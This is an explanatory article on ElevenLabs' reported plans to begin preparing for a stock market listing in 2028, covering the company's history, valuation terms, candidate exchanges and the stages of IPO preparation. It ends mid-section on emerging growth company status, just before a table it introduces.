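# ElevenLabs and its plan to start preparing for a stock market listing in 2028

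## The company and what its chief executive said

ElevenLabs is a voice AI company whose software turns text into speech, imitates particular people's voices and holds conversations over the phone. Mati Staniszewski, its chief executive, and Piotr Dabkowski founded it in 2022. Its shares do not yet trade on any stock exchange. In an interview at the Bloomberg Tech event in London on 3 November 2026, Staniszewski told Bloomberg's Tom Mackenzie that ElevenLabs could start preparing in 2028 for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange.

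Yazhou Sun reported the interview for Bloomberg, and Dina (2026) quoted from it the next day in *ElevenLabs IPO preparations could start in 2028, says its CEO*, for the technology site The Next Web. "We'd love to IPO, build a public company," said Staniszewski, the chief executive. He added that an IPO was "not an end in itself" and called it "a step in the journey". According to Sacra, an investor research site, he described beginning the preparations in 2028 as a good goal but did not commit to a listing date.

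In the reported remarks, Staniszewski did not give a date for a listing, name an exchange, say how much an IPO might raise or mention a filing with a regulator. ElevenLabs has not announced any of these since.

He spoke of starting to prepare for a listing, and a company can prepare without going on to list. Preparing means bringing the company's accounts, financial controls and governance up to the standard that public markets require. The company is then IPO-ready and can list when it chooses, but it may wait for years because share prices are low or because private investors keep offering money on good terms. To list, it must publish a prospectus, the legal document with audited accounts and risk factors on which investors in an IPO rely, and then sell the shares.

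Reports have given similar dates for different steps toward a possible ElevenLabs listing. In September 2026, The Information's *ElevenLabs Hires CFO, Eyes 2028 IPO* put a possible IPO in 2028. Later that month, Staniszewski told the news site Sifted that he wanted the company ready for a possible listing within two to two and a half years, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘Let our people share in some of the value’*. The November wording, about starting to prepare in 2028, is the weakest commitment of the three. The company would not be starting from nothing, since it had already hired a chief financial officer, Ethan Tandowsky, who helped take the payments company Adyen public in 2018.

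### From Polish film narration to voice agents

The founders met at a high school in Warsaw. Staniszewski then studied mathematics at Imperial College London and Dabkowski took degrees at Oxford and Cambridge, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies. When they began building things together at weekends, Staniszewski worked at the data company Palantir and Dabkowski at Google. Staniszewski, the chief executive, listed some of those projects in a 2025 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*: a recommendation algorithm, a tool for analysing cryptocurrency risk that "didn't fully work" and, in early 2021, a program that analysed how people spoke and gave them tips.

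The idea for the company came late that year, when Dabkowski and his girlfriend, who did not speak English, put on the Polish version of a film. Foreign films in Poland often have a single narrator, the *lektor*, who reads every part, male and female, in a monotone that drowns out the actors. In *AI's Inner Voice*, a Forbes profile (Martin, 2025), Staniszewski guesses that the custom is a leftover of communism that lasted because it was cheap. The two founders thought software could let a Polish audience hear the original actor's voice and delivery in Polish. They pooled their savings, and by May 2022 both had left their jobs.

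ElevenLabs sold text-to-speech before it sold dubbing. In late 2022 it gave a group of test users a small text box that turned whatever they typed, up to roughly the length of a tweet, into speech. One tester, an author, pasted in an entire book, downloaded the audio and got it onto an audiobook platform at a time when most platforms banned AI narration. Listeners gave it good reviews, and the author came back with friends who wanted the same thing. ElevenLabs released its dubbing product about a year later.

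That text box ran on text-to-speech, which is still the core of the business. A text-to-speech model predicts the next stretch of sound, much as a chatbot's language model predicts the next fragment of a word, and the right sound can depend on words that come later. Staniszewski gives the example of a line in a novel, "What a wonderful day", which a narrator would read cheerfully unless the next words were "I said sarcastically". *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) gives another example, "I need you to stay calm", which a doctor would say gently to a frightened patient and a character in a game would shout at his squad. Older systems missed most of this and sounded flat.

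The high-quality recordings needed to train a speech model are much scarcer than text. Many lack an accurate transcript, and almost none come with notes on the speaker's emotion or emphasis. So ElevenLabs built its own transcription system and hired people to label recordings by hand. Voice coaches trained the labellers and checked their work.

The model takes two inputs: the text and a voice, which is stored as a set of numerical characteristics. Staniszewski said the model learned these characteristics during training, although an engineer could have chosen them in advance, such as the speaker's sex or age. The model then combines the two inputs, so the same sentence sounds different in a calm voice than in a lively one.

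In voice cloning, a user uploads recordings of a person, and the software makes a synthetic voice that can read any text aloud and sound like that person. Dubbing combines this with translation. When the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, Fridman spoke English and Modi spoke Hindi. ElevenLabs produced one version with both men speaking English and another with both speaking Hindi. The company also worked with Epic Games to recreate Darth Vader's voice so that Fortnite players could talk to him. Cloning works without the speaker's permission, so any protection has to come from separate checks. Contrary Research notes that ElevenLabs has consent and verification procedures for cloning.

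The newest and fastest-growing part of the business is voice agents, AI systems that hold spoken conversations and carry out tasks. Suppose a customer rings a shop to return a pair of shoes. One model turns the caller's words into text. A large language model, typically from another company, uses that text and the shop's returns policy to generate a reply, which a text-to-speech model turns into audio. Another model handles turn-taking so that the agent does not talk over the caller. To refund the customer, the agent also needs a connection to the shop's own systems, and Staniszewski said that with large customers these connections probably take the most time.

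At the time of the podcast, ElevenLabs ran the steps as a chain of separate models and was also developing a single model for all of them. Staniszewski expected the single model to be faster and somewhat more expressive but less reliable, which is a serious drawback for a bank or an insurer.

ElevenLabs' first customers were authors and video makers, followed by publishers such as HarperCollins and games companies such as Paradox Interactive. In September 2026, the company said large organisations now brought in 55% of its revenue, up from 40% a year earlier. Later that month, in a post on its new valuation, ElevenLabs (2026) named Stripe, Deutsche Telekom, the insurer Admiral and the governments of Ukraine and Greece among those that had rolled out its agents since February. It said the agents were handling more than 15 million conversations a week, on tasks like renewing insurance policies,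 upgrading phone plans and booking medical appointments. These are the company's own figures, and it chose which ones to publish. At a product launch in New York, Staniszewski predicted that within a few years conversational agents would be as essential to every enterprise as cloud computing or payments, according to Murphy's (2026) post on the company blog, *Building the interaction layer for AI*.

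ElevenLabs says it has more than 800 staff and was valued at $22 billion in a share sale in September 2026. Its annual recurring revenue has reached $700 million, according to one unnamed person cited in a Bloomberg report, which *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises. The company declined to comment on Bloomberg's report.

### The financial terms

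Those last two measures, valuation and annual recurring revenue, are easy to misread. Quill, an invented company, has 10 million shares, all held by its founders, staff and a few investors. Its revenue from monthly subscriptions rose steadily from $500,000 in January to $1 million in December.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the current rate of subscription and contract revenue, scaled up to a year. In December, Quill's ARR is 12 times $1 million, or $12 million. Its recognised revenue, the amount accounting rules allow it to record for the year just ended, is about $9 million, because the earlier months were smaller. Both numbers are correct, but ARR is based on the pace at the end of the year, so the faster a company grows, the more its ARR exceeds its recognised revenue. The calculation also assumes that customers will stay. Companies calculate ARR themselves, without an audit, and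 may count different things in it.

Now an investor buys a million shares in Quill at $12 each. Valuation is the price of one share in a deal multiplied by the total number of shares, so if Quill still has 10 million shares, its valuation is $120 million. Dividing that by ARR gives a revenue multiple of 10. The investor paid only $12 million, and the valuation assumes that every other share is also worth $12, which might not hold if shareholders tried to sell them all.

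The $12 million goes to whoever sold the shares. In a tender offer, staff or other holders sell existing shares, so Quill's employees would get the money and Quill would get nothing. In a primary sale, the company creates new shares and keeps the proceeds. Quill would then have $12 million more to spend and 11 million shares instead of 10 million, and at the same $12 a share its valuation would be $132 million. The existing holders would own a smaller percentage of a company with more cash.

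An IPO can include both new and existing shares. The larger change for Quill would come afterwards, when buyers and sellers would set a new share price every trading day. A private valuation stays the same until the next deal, however the business does in the meantime.

ElevenLabs raised $500 million in February 2026 by selling new shares. Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs raises $500M, says building towards IPO* (2026) lists the voice agent business, research and international expansion as uses for the money. In September, existing shareholders sold $300 million of shares in a tender offer at a $22 billion valuation, so that money went to them rather than to the company.

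In its post on that deal, the company said its first funding round, in 2022, valued it at $9 million. The valuation has therefore grown about 2,400-fold in four years. A share from that first round will have gained less, because ElevenLabs has sold new shares since. Each sale adds to the valuation even if the price per share doesn't change, as when Quill's valuation went from $120 million to $132 million.

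## When and where ElevenLabs has said it might list

In July 2025, more than a year before the Bloomberg Tech event, Staniszewski told CNBC that ElevenLabs would like to be ready for an IPO within five years, "if the market is right". Newsio's *AI voice startup ElevenLabs pushes global expansion* (2025) carries the interview. ElevenLabs was valued at $3.3 billion at the time. By March 2026 its valuation was $11 billion and it aimed to be ready in two to three years, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs Aims to Be IPO-Ready in Two or Three Years*. Bloomberg added that this could make ElevenLabs one of the first AI companies started in Europe to prepare for an IPO.

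The table lists the statements in order, with the verb each report used. The last column is calculated by counting forward from the date of each report.

| Date | Reported by | Wording | Calendar dates (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | Newsio, from CNBC | "would like to be ready" for an IPO within five years | Ready by July 2030 |
| 4 February 2026 | Tech.eu | "building towards" an IPO | None |
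| March 2026 | Bloomberg | "plans to be ready" in two to three years | Ready between March 2028 and March 2029 |
| 8 September 2026 | The Information | "eyes a possible IPO" in 2028 | Listed during 2028 |
| 30 September 2026 | Dina, from Sifted | "wants to be ready" for a possible listing in two to two and a half years | Ready between about September 2028 and March 2029 |
| 3 November 2026 | Dina, from Bloomberg | "could start preparing" in 2028 | Preparation starts between January and December 2028; no date for being ready |

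Only The Information put a year on the IPO itself, and the phrasing there is the publication's own, not a quotation from Staniszewski.

Some outlets made the plans sound more definite than Staniszewski had. PYMNTS's *Voice AI Startup ElevenLabs Plans to Add Hubs Around the World* described the CNBC interview as a plan to launch an IPO within five years. *ElevenLabs is preparing for an IPO in the next 2-3 years*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, reported the March interview as a plan to go "fully public" in that time. An employee who read only those two articles might expect to be able to sell shares on an exchange by March 2029, although Staniszewski had spoken only of being ready.

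### Whether the November wording is a delay

The 2025 target was loose. In March 2026, ElevenLabs brought the latest date forward by sixteen months, from July 2030 to March 2029. In September, it kept that latest date but moved the earliest from March to September 2028. The range would be expected to narrow as a fixed date gets closer, but its midpoint also moved, from September to the end of December 2028, so the plan may already have slipped by about three months.

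Staniszewski's November statement is harder to compare with the September range because he said when preparation would start but not when it would finish. Whether the two are consistent depends on what he counts as preparation and how long it takes.

He may have meant all of the preparation, from bringing the accounts and controls up to standard to writing the prospectus. Advisers often allow one to two years for this. If ElevenLabs started on 1 January 2028, it would be ready in January 2029 after one year of work, which is within the September range, or in January 2030 after two, which is ten months too late. If it started in December 2028, it would miss the range either way, and if the work took two years, it would also miss the July 2030 target from the CNBC interview.

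He may instead have meant only the final stage, when a company chooses its banks and drafts the prospectus. If that took nine months, ElevenLabs could start as late as the end of June 2028 and still be ready by March 2029. If it started in January, it might list in 2028, as The Information suggested.

The narrower meaning seems more likely. The September and November reports are only five weeks apart, and delaying the target by ten months or more in that time would be a sharp change of plan. The reported remarks neither withdraw the earlier target nor give a reason for moving it. The finance chief's arrival in September suggests that some early work had already begun.

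"Start preparing", however, ordinarily means that little has happened yet. Later coverage still gave 2028 as the planned start. On 26 November, *ElevenLabs celuje w wycenę 33 mld USD* (Stasiuk, 2026) reported in the Polish business daily Puls Biznesu that the company was considering beginning its preparations in 2028. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg had just reported that ElevenLabs was in early talks about a private funding round to begin in early 2027. That round could let the company wait to list, but it might equally be the last one before a listing on schedule.

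The simplest way to settle the matter would be to ask Staniszewski whether he still expects the company to be ready by March 2029. The company's conduct in 2027 should also help. If, before 2028, it appoints independent directors to oversee its accounts, hires people to deal with public shareholders and has its auditors work to public-company standards, he was probably using "preparing" to mean the final stage. If it does little of this in 2027 and he still says the company will be ready in two years, the plan has slipped. A regulatory filing would be stronger evidence but might come late, since American rules let a company submit a draft confidentially and publish it only shortly before it starts selling shares.

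### What Staniszewski has said about the venue

Staniszewski told CNBC in 2025 that ElevenLabs had not decided where to list and that the choice would depend largely on where most of its users were at the time. He said he would consider London "if the U.K. is able to start accelerating". CNBC gave some reasons for his caution. Shares in the food delivery company Deliveroo had fallen nearly 30% when it listed in London, and the American company DoorDash had since agreed to buy it. The money transfer company Wise had said a month earlier that it would move its primary listing from London to the United States.

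In March 2026 he suggested something different, a dual listing with Warsaw as one of the two exchanges. According to dev.ua, he wanted to support a new wave of innovation in his home region. The same article cites unnamed sources as saying that ElevenLabs was considering New York or London for the other exchange. That is plausible, since they are the obvious candidates, but the article also misreported being ready for an IPO as going public, so it is weak evidence of what the company was discussing.

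The Polish state bought into ElevenLabs in June 2026, when Vinci, an investment fund belonging to the state development bank BGK, invested $11 million, according to Rzeczpospolita's *BGK inwestuje w ElevenLabs. Ma powstać centrum sztucznej inteligencji AI Lab Poland* (2026). Vinci was the first Polish institution to invest in the company. The finance minister, Andrzej Domański, said the amount mattered less than the signal that the state wanted to support Polish companies and companies investing in Poland. ElevenLabs said it would spend the money on an AI centre in the country. Vinci's stake of about 0.1% gives it almost no say over where the shares trade, though a Warsaw listing would be popular with the government, which has made a point of calling the company partly Polish.

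The 2025 criterion, where the users are, does not clearly favour any of the three cities. ElevenLabs has said that people at more than three-quarters of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use its technology. It also has large European customers such as Deutsche Telekom and Revolut. Staniszewski did not say whether he would count a person with a free account the same as a large business customer, which could change the result.

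### Where the company is incorporated

ElevenLabs operates through at least two companies. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) describes one of them, Eleven Labs Inc., as a Delaware corporation with its principal place of business in New York. The law firm filed the complaint in a federal court in Illinois on behalf of seven people who allege that ElevenLabs trained its models on their voices without permission. The other company, Eleven Labs Ltd, is a private company in London that has existed since 4 January 2022, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ELEVEN LABS LTD (13826669)*, an entry in the UK's official company register.

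The Delaware corporation is probably the parent, the company in which investors hold their shares. Under the terms of service that ElevenLabs (2026) updated in October, it contracts with every customer outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The plaintiffs in Illinois also describe it as the company that develops and runs the voice models. American venture capital funds have led ElevenLabs' largest funding rounds, and such funds usually prefer to own shares in a Delaware corporation.

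This is an inference, and neither the lawsuit nor the terms of service prove it. A prospectus would settle it, because it must name the company whose shares are on sale. The answer could also change before then, because groups sometimes create a new holding company shortly before an IPO, in whichever country suits the listing, and swap the old shares for shares in it.

Sources also disagree about where ElevenLabs has its headquarters. CNBC called it a London company. Stanciuc (2026) did too, in *EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund in talks to invest in ElevenLabs*, and thought it an odd choice for an EU-backed fund because London is outside the EU. The World Economic Forum's short company profile, *ElevenLabs*, places it in New York, as does a Washington lobbying registration in which Mehlman Consulting gave its client's address as Madison Avenue.

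The sources mostly describe different things. In July 2025 London was the company's largest office, followed by New York and Warsaw, and Staniszewski met CNBC at the London office, so a journalist would reasonably call ElevenLabs a London company. An American form requires the American corporation's address, which is in New York. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit make the more specific claim that the corporation's principal place of business is New York. In federal court, that means the place from which its senior managers direct it. ElevenLabs could dispute the claim if Staniszewski and the rest of the management in fact run the company from London.

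For an IPO, where a company is incorporated matters more than its address. A Delaware corporation that lists in New York counts as a domestic company, so it must file the full set of US reports under US accounting rules. A company incorporated abroad can often follow lighter reporting requirements. A Delaware corporation could also list in London or Warsaw, but it would still be subject to US securities law if it sold new shares there.

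### New York, London and Warsaw compared

New York has by far the most investor money and the most listed software and AI companies to compare ElevenLabs with. The company's existing shareholders are mainly American, as Zatoński (2026) points out in *ElevenLabs wycenione na 22 mld USD*. Wellington Management and T. Rowe Price, which led the September tender offer, are American fund managers that hold large amounts of listed shares. They can buy shares in London or Warsaw, but New York is their home market.

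London also has large international investors, but domestic demand is weak because British pension funds have been reducing their holdings of British shares for decades. Warsaw's exchange is small for a company as large as ElevenLabs. Zatoński converts ElevenLabs' $22 billion valuation into almost 85 billion zloty, and only two Polish companies on the exchange were worth more at the time: the oil company Orlen, at 170 billion, and the bank PKO BP, at 155 billion.

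If ElevenLabs sold a tenth of its shares at that valuation, it would raise $2.2 billion, or about 8.5 billion zloty. The online marketplace Allegro raised roughly 9.2 billion zloty in 2020, in what was then Warsaw's largest IPO. A sale in Warsaw alone would therefore have to raise close to a record amount, and Polish funds would be buying a company unlike almost anything else they own. In New York, a $2.2 billion IPO would be large but not unusual.

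Some funds hold every share in an index, so a company that joins the index gains shareholders who buy regardless of its prospects. The most valuable index to join is the S&P 500. A committee chooses its members, and its criteria have traditionally included a year of trading and a profit both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. From July 2025 a company also needed a market value of at least $22.7 billion, slightly more than ElevenLabs' valuation in September 2026. Incorporation in Delaware would help but would not be enough, because the committee also considers where a company's assets and revenue are. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, has no profit test.

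London's FTSE 100 would be easier to get into. It ranks companies by market value and also has no profit test, and at $22 billion ElevenLabs would be well inside the top hundred. Since September 2025 the index has accepted shares that trade in dollars or euros. But the index provider assigns every company a nationality, and for a Delaware corporation it would consider where most of the trading takes place. If most trading were in New York, ElevenLabs could be left out even with a London listing. Warsaw's main index, the WIG20, consists of the exchange's largest and most traded companies. It has included companies incorporated abroad, such as Allegro when it was a Luxembourg company. Far less money tracks the WIG20 than either of the other two indexes.

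Listing rules in London and New York have converged, so they are a weaker argument against London than they were a few years ago. In July 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, merged London's two main categories of share listing into one. It dropped most compulsory shareholder votes on large acquisitions and the requirement for a three-year financial track record, and made it easier for founders to keep control through shares with extra votes. New prospectus rules followed in January 2026. New York has long allowed founders to hold extra votes and relies mainly on disclosure, backed by the threat of lawsuits.

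Warsaw follows EU rules, which the EU has also been loosening. The EU's Listing Act of 2024 cut the proportion of shares that must be in public hands from 25% to 10%, the same as in London, and gave member states until June 2026 to change their own laws. At a $22 billion valuation, the cut lowers the minimum public holding from $5.5 billion to $2.2 billion, which matters to founders who want to sell as little of the company as possible. The Warsaw exchange, GPW, actively courts companies. Its *IPO Handbook* describes it as the leader in Central and Eastern Europe and guides prospective issuers through the process, from the first marketing to the period after listing.

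Britain charges a 0.5% tax on purchases of shares in British companies. The United States has no equivalent, only a small regulatory fee on sales. Poland taxes private sales of shares at 1% but exempts ordinary trades through a broker on the exchange.

In November 2025, four months after Staniszewski's remark about the UK accelerating, the British government gave newly listed companies a three-year exemption from the tax. Whether the tax would apply to ElevenLabs' shares after that depends on where the company is incorporated and headquartered. Foreign companies' shares usually trade in London through depositary interests, electronic certificates that stand for the underlying shares. These are free of the tax only if, among other things, the company is not centrally managed and controlled from the UK. A Delaware corporation whose board made its main decisions in London could fail that condition,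 in which case investors would begin paying 0.5% in the fourth year. The company could avoid this if its board met and actually made its decisions outside the UK.

New York currently looks the most likely main venue. The parent company is probably American, most of the investors are American, and buyers there pay no tax on share purchases. London's advantages are the company's large office there, easy entry to the FTSE 100 and the reforms made since 2024, which partly meet Staniszewski's condition. Warsaw makes more sense as a second exchange than as the only one.

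### How a dual listing works and what it costs

In a dual listing, a company's shares trade on two exchanges. If ElevenLabs listed in New York and Warsaw, it would not have to create separate Polish shares. Most of its shares would be held in the American central depository, which keeps ownership records for brokers. The Polish depository would hold some of them through a link to the American one and credit them to Polish brokers' accounts. Someone who bought a share in Warsaw could then ask a broker to move it to New York and sell it there.

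That ability to move shares keeps the two prices close together. Suppose shares in Quill, the invented company from earlier, trade at $12 in New York and a dollar is worth 4 zloty. The price in Warsaw should then be 48 zloty. If it falls to 46, a trader can buy in Warsaw, sell in New York for the equivalent of 48 and keep 2 zloty a share, minus the costs of transferring the shares and changing currency. These trades push the Warsaw price up and the New York price down until the gap is too small to profit from.

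A dual listing works best when both exchanges are open. Warsaw trades from nine until about five, and New York's regular session opens at 3:30 p.m. Polish time, so they overlap for only about an hour and a half. If ElevenLabs published bad news after Warsaw closed, its Polish shareholders could not sell there until the next morning. London and Warsaw are open together for almost the whole trading day.

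The company would normally have a primary listing on one exchange and a secondary listing, with lighter obligations, on the other. A secondary listing in London does not qualify a company for the FTSE 100, so if ElevenLabs made New York its main market, it could not also count on funds that track that index to buy its shares.

Dual listings cost more at the start, largely because of the legal work. A New York and Warsaw listing would generally need one prospectus for the American regulator and another that meets EU rules, and lawyers would have to make sure that both contained the same information for investors. A London and Warsaw listing would also need two approvals, because since Brexit the EU no longer automatically accepts a prospectus that the British regulator has approved. ElevenLabs would not need a second set of accounts, though, since the EU and the UK both accept accounts that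 foreign companies prepare under American rules.

After listing in Warsaw and New York, the company would pay fees to both exchanges and answer to two regulators with different disclosure rules. EU rules require a company to publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible, with limited exceptions. American rules rely more on regular reports and a list of events that trigger a filing. If a customer worth a tenth of ElevenLabs' revenue gave notice, the company might have some choice about when to disclose it under the American rules and very little under the European ones. In practice it would have to follow the stricter rule everywhere, because it could not tell investors in Warsaw something it kept from those in New York.

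Trading in a dual-listed company also tends to concentrate on one exchange, because buyers and sellers both prefer the busier market. If nearly all the trading in ElevenLabs took place in New York, the Warsaw listing could have few trades and a wide gap between buying and selling prices. Polish savers can already buy American shares through their brokers, so the listing would mainly spare them the currency conversion and foreign paperwork. The company's practical gains would also be modest, consisting of some extra demand from Polish funds and shares in zloty for its growing Warsaw staff. The cost would be small for a company worth $22 billion, and Staniszewski has said he wants a Warsaw listing to encourage other companies in the region, a reason that does not depend on the listing recovering its cost.

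## What preparing for an IPO involves

PwC's *Roadmap for an IPO* (2025) allows one to two years for preparation. *Gunderson's IPO Readiness Guide*, from Gunderson Dettmer, a law firm that works with start-ups, starts 18 to 24 months before the listing. The *IPO Guidebook* (2026) from Gibson Dunn, another law firm, has a shorter timetable, with six to twelve months for planning and then about three and a half to five and a half months between the first full meeting with the banks and the first day of trading.

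The table applies Gibson Dunn's durations to ElevenLabs, assuming a New York listing and an invented first trading day of Thursday 26 April 2029. Staniszewski said in September that he wanted the company to be ready by March 2029 at the latest, a few weeks before that date.

| Stage | Typical duration | Dates for a first trade on 26 April 2029 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: accounts, controls, board | 6 to 12 months | Begins between mid-November 2027 and mid-July 2028 |
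| First meeting with banks and lawyers, then drafting | 4 to 6 weeks | Begins between 14 November 2028 and 11 January 2029 |
| Regulator reads the confidential draft | 4 weeks | Begins between 26 December 2028 and 8 February 2029 |
| Company answers comments and redrafts | 4 to 10 weeks | Begins between 23 January and 8 March 2029 |
| Public can read the prospectus | 15 days | Begins between 3 and 5 April 2029 |
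| Investor meetings | 5 to 7 days | Begin between 18 and 20 April 2029 |
| Pricing | The evening before trading | 25 April 2029 |

A company could start planning in the first half of 2028 and list in spring 2029 if nothing went wrong. Most problems occur in the first stage.

### Accounts, controls and the board

An American prospectus normally contains three years of audited accounts. According to Deloitte's *IPO process*, if those accounts have only had an ordinary private-company audit, auditors must carry out extra procedures and write a new report under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The company must also remove any accounting shortcuts that only private companies may use and add information that public investors expect, such as earnings per share and a breakdown by line of business.

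The rules on auditors' independence are also stricter. A firm that had helped design a client's finance software, for example, might be unable to sign the audit, and a new firm would have to start the audit again. Gunderson Dettmer says the audits are often "the biggest gating item", meaning the task that holds up all the others. Gibson Dunn names the financial statements as a frequent cause of delay.

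Which three years of audited accounts ElevenLabs would need depends on when it listed. If its financial year ends on 31 December, the age limits that Deloitte describes would let it use accounts to the end of September 2028 until 14 February 2029. A listing in January 2029 could therefore rely on audits of 2025, 2026 and 2027, while a listing from 15 February would need audits of 2026, 2027 and 2028. Both sets include 2026, the current year.

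The auditors could finish that work for 2026 later, but they would find it harder to check old contracts, share option valuations and system records, especially if the staff who kept them had left.

The latest balance sheet in the prospectus also generally cannot be more than 134 days old, so the 2028 accounts would expire on 14 May 2029. If the hypothetical April listing were delayed by three weeks, ElevenLabs would have to add first-quarter figures, and its auditors and lawyers would have to review them.

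Internal financial controls are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. A typical one prevents the salesperson who signs a contract from also recording the revenue. ElevenLabs also needs to make sure its systems count usage correctly, because it charges many customers by how much they use its software and a counting error could affect thousands of invoices.

PwC advises companies to behave as if they were public for at least two quarters before filing. Its guide *From startup to spotlight* recommends having the necessary systems in place nine to twelve months before the IPO. For an April 2029 listing, that means late April to late July 2028. A company that began choosing its accounting software in January 2028 would have four to seven months to select and install it, a short time for a business with customers and staff in many countries.

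The company can still list if it finds a material weakness, meaning a gap in its financial controls that could let a significant error through. But it must tell investors about the weakness, and fixing it may take longer than the rest of the process.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals, requires a listed company's managers to report every year on whether these controls work. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion, called an attestation. According to Deloitte, both duties begin with a newly listed company's second annual report, which for an April 2029 listing would cover 2030 and appear in early 2031.

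Gibson Dunn quotes an academic estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median American public company between 2.1% and 6.3% of its market value. A company worth $22 billion would pay a much smaller percentage, because many of the costs are fixed.

The board has to change as well. Venture investors and founders usually fill a private company's board, but the New York exchanges require a majority of independent directors within a year of listing, unless one shareholder or group controls the company. They also require an audit committee to supervise the accounts and the auditors. The committee needs one independent member at listing, a majority within 90 days and only independent members after a year.

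Finding these people can take months, since the committee needs someone with financial expertise and good candidates often sit on several boards already. Lawyers also look for deals between the company and its own directors or large shareholders, which the prospectus must disclose. If ElevenLabs buys services from a company that one of its investors controls, it would do better to find and rewrite the contract a year before filing than in the final week.

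### From choosing the banks to the first trade

The banks that run an IPO, called underwriters, investigate the company, find buyers for the shares and normally buy the shares briefly before reselling them. Companies usually invite several banks to compete for the job, and choosing among them seldom takes long. Since March 2025, a company has not had to name its banks in the first confidential draft it submits to the regulator, according to Hunton's *SEC Expands Nonpublic Review Process for All Companies Intending to Issue Securities* (2025), so the review can begin while the company is still settling each bank's role.

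Appointing banks also limits what executives can say. American law generally forbids a company to promote its shares before it has publicly filed a prospectus. Breaking this rule is known as gun-jumping. According to Gibson Dunn, the restriction starts when a company seriously considers an offering, typically when it appoints bankers. Interviews like Staniszewski's at the Bloomberg event then become risky, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can delay an offering if it thinks an executive has been stirring up demand. He was willing to talk in November, which suggests that ElevenLabs had not yet reached this stage. If he stops answering questions about an IPO, the company may have reached it.

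The company and its lawyers write the prospectus as part of a longer filing, the registration statement, and send a draft to the SEC. Since July 2017, the SEC has let companies of every size submit this draft confidentially (*Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, 2017), on condition that they publish the filing and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before the investor meetings start. Competitors do not see the figures until the company publishes them, and a company that changes its mind before then can withdraw without doing so. In the April example, ElevenLabs could send its draft to the SEC by the end of December 2028, and the public would see nothing before April.

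The SEC's staff read the draft and reply with numbered comments, each asking for an explanation or a change. The first letter generally comes within 27 days, and later ones within about two weeks of each reply. *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026) follows SpaceX through this process. SpaceX submitted its draft on 30 March 2026 and received 56 comments on 24 April, compared with an average of 22 in a sample of 50 recent IPOs. It went through four rounds and listed on 12 June, 74 days after submitting the first draft. That was slightly faster than the shortest path in Gibson Dunn's timetable, so a large number of comments does not necessarily lead to a long review.

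The staff asked about revenue recognition and repeatedly asked why SpaceX did not report its monthly active users. ElevenLabs could expect similar questions about how it calculates ARR, which contracts it includes, and why the result differs from the revenue in its accounts.

The worst delays have come from outside the review process. In the autumn of 2025 a US government shutdown stopped the SEC's staff from reviewing filings, and more than 1,000 registration statements piled up. *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (Dunshee, 2026) reports what the staff later told a conference. First comments were taking about 70 days when the government reopened on 13 November, and the average had fallen to around 30 by March 2026.

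The age limit on accounts also affected companies that had nearly finished preparing. Axios' *Open SEC doesn't open IPO season* (2025) reported that figures to 30 June would soon be too old to use, so companies had to add their third-quarter results, and that bankers expected many to wait until January.

Congress has to agree on new spending by 1 October each year, so a shutdown in late 2028 would come just as ElevenLabs was drafting its filing. If the shutdown meant that the SEC's first comments took 70 days instead of 28, the hypothetical listing would move from late April to early June. Because that is after 14 May, the company would also need its first-quarter accounts.

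Once the staff have few questions left, the company files publicly. Journalists, customers and competitors can then read about its revenue, losses and largest risks for the first time. After at least 15 days, the executives begin the roadshow, about a week of meetings with large investors. Many of these investors will already have met the executives, because companies may sound out professional investors privately before or after filing, which lawyers call testing the waters.

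During the roadshow the banks collect orders. Say Quill, the invented company from earlier, offers a million shares at between $11 and $13. Investors order three million at $12 but only 900,000 at $13. Quill could not sell all its shares at $13, so it would probably choose $12. Investors who get fewer shares than they wanted may buy more on the exchange the next day, which helps to support the price.

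The company and the banks agree the price in the evening, after the SEC has declared the registration statement effective, and trading starts the next morning. Companies that stop at this late stage usually do so because market conditions have worsened. If share prices fall sharply during the roadshow, the company has to accept a lower price or postpone, and if it postpones for long, its accounts become too old to use in the offering.

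Staff and early investors generally still cannot sell, because they will have promised the banks to keep their shares for a lock-up period, usually 180 days. This is meant to stop a rush of selling from pushing down the price. If ElevenLabs listed in late April 2029, its employees would have to wait until late October to sell, unless the banks agreed to an earlier release.

London's process has similar stages, and the Financial Conduct Authority also reviews drafts in private. The main difference is that a company joining London's main category for commercial companies needs a sponsor, an approved adviser that is often a bank. Before the listing, the sponsor must tell the regulator that it reasonably believes the company's procedures are good enough to meet its obligations and to let its directors judge its finances. No American adviser gives the SEC such an opinion. In the United States,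 an outside auditor attests to the company's controls later. Britain has no equivalent attestation, but its governance code now asks boards to declare whether their most important controls work or explain why they have not done so.

### Whether ElevenLabs would be an emerging growth company

In 2012 the US Congress eased the rules for "emerging growth companies", which are businesses that have listed recently or not yet listed and whose yearly revenue is below a set limit, currently $1.235 billion. These companies need two years of audited accounts in their prospectus instead of three. They can adopt new accounting standards on the later dates that apply to private companies, disclose less about executives' pay and skip the advisory shareholder vote on pay. Their auditors also do not have to attest to their internal controls.

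If ElevenLabs qualified in 2029, it could leave 2026 out of the prospectus and show only 2027 and 2028. Whether it would qualify depends on how fast it grows. The ceiling applies to recognised revenue for the latest complete financial year. ElevenLabs does not publish that figure, so it has to be estimated from ARR. The table below assumes that ARR is still $700 million at the end of 2026, the figure one unnamed person gave Bloomberg in November, and then grows at a steady rate. If ARR begins a year at A and grows by a fraction g, revenue for that year is about A × g ÷ ln(1 + g), which is the average ARR over the twelve months.

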